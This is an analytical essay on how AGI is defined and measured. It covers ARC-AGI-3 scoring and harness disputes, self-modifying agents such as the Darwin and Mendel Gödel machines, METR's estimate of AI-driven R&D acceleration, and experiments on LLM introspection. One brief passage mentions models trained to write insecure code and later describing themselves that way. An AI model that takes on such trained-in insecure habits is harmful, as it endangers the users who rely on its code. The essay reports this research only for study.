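The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The difference of 69 years is strange, since a machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to full automation also requiring businesses to adopt the technology. But respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some of the difference probably comes from people thinking about whole occupations in one question and separate tasks in the other. Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording a question can shift estimates by 10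 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Suppose forecasters were instead asked when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This milestone is more lenient than the charter's definition because it leaves out physical work, but stricter because it requires success in every remaining occupation and against unusually good professionals. If there were 300 such occupations, a system that beat these professionals in 299 of them would miss the milestone, although it might well meet the charter's definition. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to meet the charter's definition in 2028 and reach this milestone in 2050 without contradiction.

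Khoja forecasts that a system will probably reach an AGI Score of 95% by the end of 2030. Such a system could still be worse than a good lawyer or manager, so the forecast is also compatible with a much later date for the milestone discussed here. But different definitions do not explain all disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definition.

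## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar task

Tests of paid work mostly measure what a system can already do. A good employee can also learn a job she has never done. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in terms of this ability, as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce a lot of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

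### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

Chollet's formula gives a learner a score on each task of roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and averages the scores over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the more valuable ones.

He measures everything except skill by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long. If a learner already has the equivalent of 100 of those bits before her first game, her prior knowledge is 0.1. Experience is the relevant new information she receives while practising, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program she would still lack if she had only her prior knowledge and the simplest strategy that worked during practice. This difficulty is zero if practice covers everything she will meet later.

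Suppose two people learn the game and both reach a skill of 0.8, starting with prior knowledge of 0.1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first person needed experience of 0.3, so she scores 0.8 × 0.5/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second had to see the same situations many times before she understood them, which brought her experience to 0.7, so she scores 0.8 × 0.5/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. They play equally well, but the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A program with a winning strategy built in would score about zero even if it never lost, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

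Nobody can calculate these scores exactly because the formula, like Legg and Hutter's measure, depends on finding the shortest programs. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the only correct definition. For simplicity, he also assumed that a system keeps nothing it learned from one task to the next, so the formula doesn't cover lasting changes in the system.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. This seems right. A retired judge may learn a card game more slowly than a teenager and still reason better about a difficult legal case. Theoretical and practical cognition also include using what one has already learned, so Chollet's definition covers only part of them.

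### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that builds tests based on his proposal. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, and do so just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes its latest test, which consists of 135 simple computer games, 110 of them private.

The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys or select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on basic ideas that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and some pursue goals. The instructions tell an AI model that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning.

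In one game, selecting certain cells makes coloured parts lengthen, shorten or rotate. The player has to discover what each cell does, then work out which arrangement completes the level. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, while later levels combine what the player has learned.

The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, along with exploration, modelling and planning. But the designers decide what counts as winning, so the player has to discover the goal rather than choose it. Playing requires theoretical reasoning about how the game works and instrumental reasoning about how to win.

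### How people set the standard

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on members of the public in San Francisco, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best performance, but found that one lucky early choice could influence the scores too much.

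To score a system on a level, the baseline number of actions is divided by the number the system took, and the result is squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game, a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns a little extra credit, but a system can't score above 100% on a game. Only actions in the game count, so the score doesn't depend on how long a system thinks between moves.

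The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. On the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so it is well above a typical player's performance. For example, if only four of ten people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best performance of the ten. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

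*momom2's Shortform* puts the average human score between 40% and 80% and compares the scoring to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That comparison is too harsh, because the foundation published its rules and most of the gap between humans and models was real. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. But reporting the human score as "100%" made the gap look larger than it was. The high human baseline also makes a high score more impressive, because a system that beats it has done more than match the median person.

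### Astra's two scores

A model needs software called a harness to pass it each new picture of the game and send back its moves. The harness also determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness that is nearly the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a second harness, an adapter that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing memory.

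| Model | Date (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, adapter | September | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, adapter | November | 100% |

The later scores come from ARC Prize's list of results, which does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used an adapter.

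With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The leading models tend either to misunderstand how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. Astra used its own shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. These notes are good evidence that it was working out the rules and not just trying moves until something happened.

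How much Astra's results show about efficient learning depends on what it knew beforehand. Chollet's formula divides by both prior knowledge and experience, but the number of actions measures only experience. The foundation tries to limit prior knowledge by making the games unlike existing ones and keeping most of them private. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests, which used coloured-grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in such a puzzle to the colours the foundation uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. Without knowing what is in Astra's training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of its efficiency comes from practice on similar games.

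### A model or a system

With the standard harness, a model carries forward from one move to the next only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a long game to fit the model's context window.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

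This supports testing the whole system. People also use notes and tools, and an employer assessing an accountant's work does not take away her files. The human players are an even closer comparison because, although they had no notepads, they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. An adapter that preserves a model's reasoning lets the model do this too.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. A common harness also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

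A harness can also supply part of the intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The model could evidently carry out a suitable strategy, but its success depended on whether the harness suited the game, so its score reflects the researchers' insight as well as its own.

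TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar criticism of Astra's score. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. These figures support TNW's conclusion that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. But the adapter contains no strategy for the games, so the figures do not show that it solved them. A person whose memory failed after every move would also gain more from getting it back than from thinking harder about each move.

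According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are designed for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. This distinction makes sense under his formula. If the harness is part of the system, any knowledge of the games that its designers put into it counts as prior knowledge and lowers the score. A general-purpose memory contains no such knowledge, so it barely lowers the score.

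In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. Since Astra designed these programs itself, they are evidence of its own ability. But the human players could not write code, so Astra's results are not comparable with theirs.

If AGI is defined as an artificial system, the adapter can count as part of what is assessed. The claim is then about Astra with its memory, and a fair comparison has to give other models memory too. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without one. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Memory may also explain much of the gap between companies. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95%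 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, an older model, reached that score with the company's own harness, after scoring 30.2% in the official test.

### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system that can learn any skill a human can, and the games test a small and unusual sample of those skills. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and nothing in them changes until the player moves. Someone learning to run a clinic has to deal with colleagues who act on their own, results that depend partly on luck, and disagreement about what counts as success.

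Failing the test can therefore be strong evidence that a system is not AGI, while passing it is weaker evidence that a system is. In April 2026 ARC Prize wrote that AGI had not arrived and called its data on human players "the receipt". That was reasonable, because a system that could not learn simple games as well as people do could not learn every skill as well as people do. Now that several systems can learn these games, the data no longer show whether AGI has arrived.

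The foundation plans harder tests, perhaps of open-ended innovation. Its definition has stayed the same, although replacing each test once AI systems did well on it could look like moving the goalposts. A new test is fair if ordinary people can still learn something that the systems cannot. The longer designers search for such tasks without finding any, the stronger the case that a system meets the definition.

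### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet that learning matters more than existing skill, but they object to his use of people as the benchmark and deny that even human learning is general. They want to use speed of learning as the standard instead, and propose that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do.

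Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers human brains "extremely general" because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, and that in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

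That is true, but it is weak evidence that humans are specialised. A grid like the ones in ARC-AGI-3 can show about 10⁴⁹³² different pictures (16⁴⁰⁹⁶). Almost every possible rule for sorting them into wins and losses has no pattern, so no machine could learn it from examples either. Human generality depends on how many problems with a pattern people can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues' chess example is stronger evidence, because chess has plenty of structure and computers still play it better than any human, but a general learner does not have to be the best at everything.

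Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. That average includes all the problems without a pattern, so the theorem has little bearing on the problems people care about. They also argue, more practically, that a system with limited resources will fold proteins better if it does not also have to learn to fold laundry. This may often be true, but Astra learned these games without specialising in games, and the same model solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

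Replacing the human standard with speed would also be difficult. If a system learns a game in 40 actions, we can't tell from that number alone whether it learned quickly. We could compare it with other systems or with the fewest actions possible, but the human result shows what a learner can achieve without knowing the game in advance. The proposed definition also requires a system to exceed humans at everything they can do. It limits the further tasks to useful ones but doesn't define "useful", so someone still has to choose the tasks. Chollet used people as the standard because he thought every measure of intelligence depends on such a choice.

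Measuring speed does have an advantage once systems overtake people. ARC-AGI-3 gives almost no extra credit for beating the human baseline, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% does not show whether it needed half as many actions as a person or a tenth as many. Publishing the number of actions alongside the score would keep the comparison with people and let researchers measure further progress.

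## Systems that modify themselves: does generality require self-transformation?

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system learns a game, but a system can do well without retaining anything after the game ends. Several accounts of general intelligence require a more lasting change, which they call adaptation or self-transformation. Across these accounts, the terms refer to at least four different abilities.

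A nurse's career shows the differences. She learns to insert a drip and can still do it a month later, so she has retained a new skill. She meets patients who are in pain but have no injury, and revises her concept of pain. After years of caring for dying people, she stops trying to prolong every life and tries instead to make her patients' remaining time good, which is a change of goal. But she cannot redesign the mechanism she thinks with, for instance by rewiring her brain to learn faster.

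Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to retain what it learns, since no system can score 100% on their measure without long-term memory storage. Negarestani requires it to revise its concepts and goals, and Wolfendale thinks the ability to revise goals is part of what makes a reasoner a person. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, holds that a system on the way to AGI must be able to change its own structure, such as its number of layers, to suit the problem, and that a fully general system must also form its own goals.

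A large language model given a problem that suits a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, can write and run a program that builds one. Kriuk criticizes such models because they do not become decision trees themselves. But a statistician also builds the tree with a program rather than by changing her brain, and people do not consider her less intelligent for that.

### Rewriting only after a proof

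A machine that redesigned itself might easily make itself worse. As a safeguard, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Gödel Machines* that the machine could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, what is known about the environment, the machine's own starting code, and a utility function *u*. Typically *u* is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Searching for proofs takes computing time, which can reduce *u*.

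The searcher generates possible rewrites and, for each one, looks for a proof that

*u*(switch to the new code now) > *u*(keep the current code).

The machine rewrites its code as soon as it proves that switching now is better than keeping the current code and possibly finding a better rewrite later. It therefore will not accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher.

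The proof doesn't have to cover every detail. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It might adopt a new goal as a means, but it never evaluates whether its original standard was worth having. It can also make itself less intelligent. Schmidhuber notes that if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Self-modification in pursuit of a fixed goal therefore need not lead to generality.

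The design remains impractical partly because its search for proofs is so slow. The initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 32 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1/32²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second could take tens of thousands of years to give that program a single step. The machine may rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it must first use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

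Many useful changes also have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much in such cases either. But people routinely adopt improvements by trying them out, without proving that they work.

### Testing instead of proof

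In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that tries out changes to itself. They argue that proving a change will help is hopeless for real AI agents because its effect depends on too many details. For example, a new testing tool might help one agent and confuse another.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

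Keeping the weaker versions was useful because the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects, twice fell below its parent's score before recovering. By the end of 80 rounds, agents had learned to edit single lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) improves the diagnosis of failures. In the original system, an agent bases each change on one failure. In this successor, it can also compare its attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's. If an agent fails two tasks, the fault may well lie in something both require. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the new method reached 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for an earlier method that used single failures and the same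 number of tests.

| System and test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin, Polyglot (full set) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel, Polyglot (subset) | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench Pro (agent developed on Polyglot) | 16.7% | 26.7% |

The two systems used different language models, so only the gains within each row are informative. Some gains carry over to new settings. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent from their SWE-bench run, the model scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original agent.

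Unlike proof, testing can make a change look good by luck or because the change suits the particular test. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the Darwin system's search, the score rose from 14% to 38%, but the best agent scored only 30.7% on the full set. Mendel likewise gained 42 points on Polyglot but only 10 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. These agents also only had to improve at coding, where results are easy to check.

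Neither system changed its underlying language model. Zhang and colleagues also kept the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive fixed, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. If the harness counts as part of the system, as it reasonably can for GPT-6 Astra, these agents did redesign part of their mechanism. But this is the part most like a person's tools and working habits, which people also redesign.

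### What a model keeps after a task

A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. The system keeps mostly text from one task to the next, such as notes or records of past conversations, and its software puts these back into the context window when they seem relevant. Developers can also train the model further, but Kriuk points out that people have to choose the settings, so the model is not adapting by itself.

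Notes are a form of memory, but they do not replace every kind of learning. A nurse who has only read good instructions for inserting a drip is worse at it than one who has done it 200 times. An agent that relies on notes has to find, reread and apply the right ones each time. This may be enough for filing expense claims, but it is less likely to be enough for a skill that nobody can fully put into words.

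Updating the weights could store such skills, but it tends to damage old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new material, and nothing in the basic procedure protects what the model could do before. One remedy is to minimise

*L*(*θ*) + *λ* Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²,

where *L* is the error on the new material, *θ*ᵢ* is the old value of weight *i*, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight. A large *λ* protects old skills but leaves little room for new ones, and a small *λ* does the opposite. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training, or train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone.

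A more recent method lets the model contribute to its own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to turn a new passage into study material, which a program then used to update the model's weights. The model's accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it took in more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

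### Improving a successor

Larger changes to a model's mechanism usually come with the next model, and AI systems now help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this help has sped up Anthropic's progress.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that the company's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

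Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

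If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each contributes one unit a year and growth in computing power stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work increases, the work must increase by a factor of 3² = 9. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, settles on roughly ten, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

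All this is strong evidence that AI systems can help redesign AI systems. But a Claude model that helps train its successor keeps the same weights, so it has not transformed itself in the ordinary sense.

Someone could reply that the system is the whole series of models together with the company that builds them. Negarestani allows a system to consist of several agents, and this larger system certainly changes its own mechanism. But it includes Anthropic's researchers, so it is only partly artificial. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers saw signs that it might soon. If models came to run the whole process, the series could reasonably be called an artificial system that transforms itself. It would still be strange to require this ability for human-level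 intelligence, since very few people could design an AI model.

### The case for the requirement

Pei Wang defines intelligence more strictly than most benchmark designers do, as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited memory and computing power, and new problems can arrive at any time and may concern things it has never encountered. A program that sorts names perfectly is not intelligent on this definition, because it already has everything it needs. A model that stopped learning when its training ended would not be intelligent either, however many problems it could solve.

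This makes learning essential, but not redesigning the learning mechanism. Wang's own system, NARS, keeps its rules of inference fixed. Its beliefs and concepts both change with experience, because the meaning of a term depends on what the system has learned about it. In his overview of the field, Wang describes NARS as general in that it can *try* to solve any problem it can represent, though it may not succeed.

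David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas go further in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2017). They object to defining intelligence as how well a finished agent achieves given goals, because this leaves out how the agent and its goals came to exist. For them, intelligence is the process in which an agent, its values and its way of making sense of the world take shape. A baby, for example, acquires an adult's goals as she grows up, rather than starting with them and getting better at achieving them.

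This describes childhood well, but it changes the question from how well someone reasons to whether they are still developing. Two adults may reason equally well even if one is still developing and the other has hardly changed in 20 years. Weinbaum and Veitas would see more intelligence at work in the first, while an employer or a patient would care how well each reasons now.

A simpler argument, which relies on neither theory, is that a general system must be able to change itself because the world keeps producing situations that nobody foresaw, and a fixed repertoire covers only those its designers prepared for. The weakness of this argument is that a fixed system can handle situations its designers didn't prepare for. A finite set of grammatical rules can produce an unlimited number of sentences, and an ordinary computer can run programs that its makers never imagined. Astra worked out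 the rules of unfamiliar games by taking notes while it played, without any change to its weights.

The argument does show that something in the system has to change, even if only the contents of its memory. How long the change must last depends on the task. Someone who learns a job over a year has to remember in December what she found out in March.

### Amnesia and the unchangeable brain

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hardly form any new lasting memories of facts or events. He could hold a conversation but forgot it soon after his attention moved elsewhere. Two years after the surgery he had an IQ of 112, which is above average. He clearly still had general intelligence, so general intelligence does not seem to require retaining new knowledge.

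Molaison could still learn some things, which makes him an imperfect example. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. But this learning gives little support to the claim that generality requires self-transformation, because his ability to reason about a new problem did not depend on his skill at tracing stars.

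A better reply is that Molaison had acquired his language and concepts before the operation. His case shows that a mind can keep reasoning after it stops storing new knowledge, but not that it could have developed without ever storing any. But a language model also acquires its abilities in training and then stops learning. On this reply, then, a general reasoner must have learned at some point, but need not still be able to learn.

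The definition of AGI as human-level cognition requires more than general reasoning, because it sets a minimum for every capacity. Molaison fell far below the ordinary level in one of them, and this also impaired his practical reasoning. He could not carry out a plan that took weeks, and he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A system with the same limitation could be generally intelligent and still not be an AGI by this definition. An AGI must therefore still retain skills, although notes might meet this requirement if they let the system improve with practice as people do.

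Artificial general intelligence does not require a system to redesign its own mechanism, because no human can do that. Learning changes the connections in a person's brain, but it does not let her choose a better way for her brain to learn. People instead improve their tools and methods, as the Darwin and Mendel agents did. A definition that sets its minimum at human ability cannot demand more than that, even if machines that go further turn out to be far more capable.

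Unless instrumentalism is true, an AGI must be able to revise its goals to the degree that ordinary people can.

Revising concepts has the strongest claim to being required for generality, because it is part of sapience. Someone who learns that whales are mammals has to give up the idea that they breathe through gills, and expect them to feed their young on milk. A speaker who accepted the new sentence but changed nothing else would be close to Brandom's parrot. Molaison could follow such consequences while a conversation lasted, and a model with frozen weights can do so within its context window. It is harder to do this in a long project, where a concept may turn out to be wrong halfway through and the system has to find and correct everything it based on that concept.

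## Introspection experiments: does generality require self-understanding?

A system needs some understanding of itself to correct everything it has based on a mistaken concept. Goertzel and Pennachin included "self-understanding" in their 2007 definition of AGI, but the term covers at least four abilities, and a system could have some of them without the others.

A translator may have all four. She knows some of her own abilities, for instance that she can translate novels but not contracts. She can predict her own behaviour, such as leaving a long job until the last evening. While she works, she can detect some of her internal states, such as boredom. When a colleague shows her that she has translated one term in two incompatible ways, she accepts that she has to defend one version or change it. Treating her judgements as claims she must answer for can be called "answerability".

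None of these abilities is consciousness in the sense of subjective experience. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some scholars think introspection, the awareness of one's own thought processes, is closely related to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion. Experimenters can test whether a system's reports about itself are accurate and what causes them without settling this disagreement, but an accurate report does not show that the system feels anything.

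### Predicting one's own answers

An outsider can often predict what someone will do, so a correct self-prediction is not enough to show introspection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They trained Meta's Llama 70B on questions about its own answers. One kind of question gave the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the word Llama would add. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable OpenAI model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They also repeated the experiment with the models' roles swapped, and tested both models on new sets of prompts.

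| Accuracy in predicting | Llama 70B's answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, and GPT-4o still predicted Llama less accurately than Llama did after being given more examples of Llama's behaviour. The models may succeed by starting to work out their own response. If Llama would continue the sentence with "Fuji", it can compute that word internally and read off its second letter, "u". GPT-4o would compute its own continuation, which may be a different word.

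This explanation, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation, also fits what the models failed to do. They could not usefully predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, presumably because a story is too long to work out internally. Self-simulation is a modest kind of self-knowledge. Someone who imagines a menu to find out what she would order learns something about herself, but not how she chooses.

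Researchers had already used a similar method to study models' knowledge of their own abilities. Before a model answered a question, they asked it how likely it was to get the answer right. One such study, cited by Binder and colleagues, compared models and found mixed but generally positive evidence that a model judges its own knowledge better than another model does.

Models can also describe habits they have learned. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. When asked about themselves, the models produced descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure", although this training had not included such descriptions. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text may have linked insecure code with admissions of writing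 it, so that learning to write the code also made the models more likely to produce the admissions.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment for which that explanation does not work. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision, as if a house buyer had to count the garden three times as heavily as the kitchen. The models reported these weights accurately, and they could not have learned them from text on the internet. But they may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training, rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

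### Introspection or a good guess

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. In one of their examples, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word.

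In the tests in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own sampling temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did from the same text. They went by the style of the sentence, as any reader could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, while one asked for a "factual" sentence reported a low one.

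To distinguish introspection from guessing, an experimenter has to show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. If the outsider is a very different model, the first model may predict itself better only because the two had different training. Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models, such as ones that differed only in their random starting values.

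They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences in which one sentence was grammatical and the other was not. For each pair, they calculated a model's direct preference,

log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

where *P* is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If it answered by consulting its own probabilities, its answers should have matched those probabilities more closely than they matched a near-twin's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or when they asked which word better continued a text. The models were mostly right about grammar, but not because they had special access to their own probabilities.

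However, the questions were about English, not about the models. Someone deciding whether a sentence is grammatical should think about the language, not about how likely she is to say it. Singh and colleagues mention a theory that people learn even their own beliefs this way. For example, a person looks at the sky when she is asked whether she believes it will rain. A model could therefore be able to say what it believes without access to its probabilities.

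### Planting a concept

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test in which the text gives no clue to the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first recorded a Claude model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on a prompt about a word such as "bread". He then subtracted its average activations on prompts about other words. This leaves a list of numbers *v* that represents the concept. He planted the concept by changing the activations *h* at one layer of the network to

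*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. If the model had written the word first, it might have inferred the concept from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its true rate is probably below about 3%. Injecting a concept also did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

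Failures were more common than successes. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly influenced the answer, but the model didn't report it.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's previous answer, where it made no sense, and Claude called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the activations before the word, Claude accepted it as intended. Claude apparently judged whether it had intended the word by comparing it with those earlier activations. This matters for answerability because an agent that answers for its claims has to know which claims are its own.

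In 2026, other researchers repeated the injection test on models whose activations anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the parts of the network responsible.

| Model | Study | Noticed a concept | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
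| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | not separately reported | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
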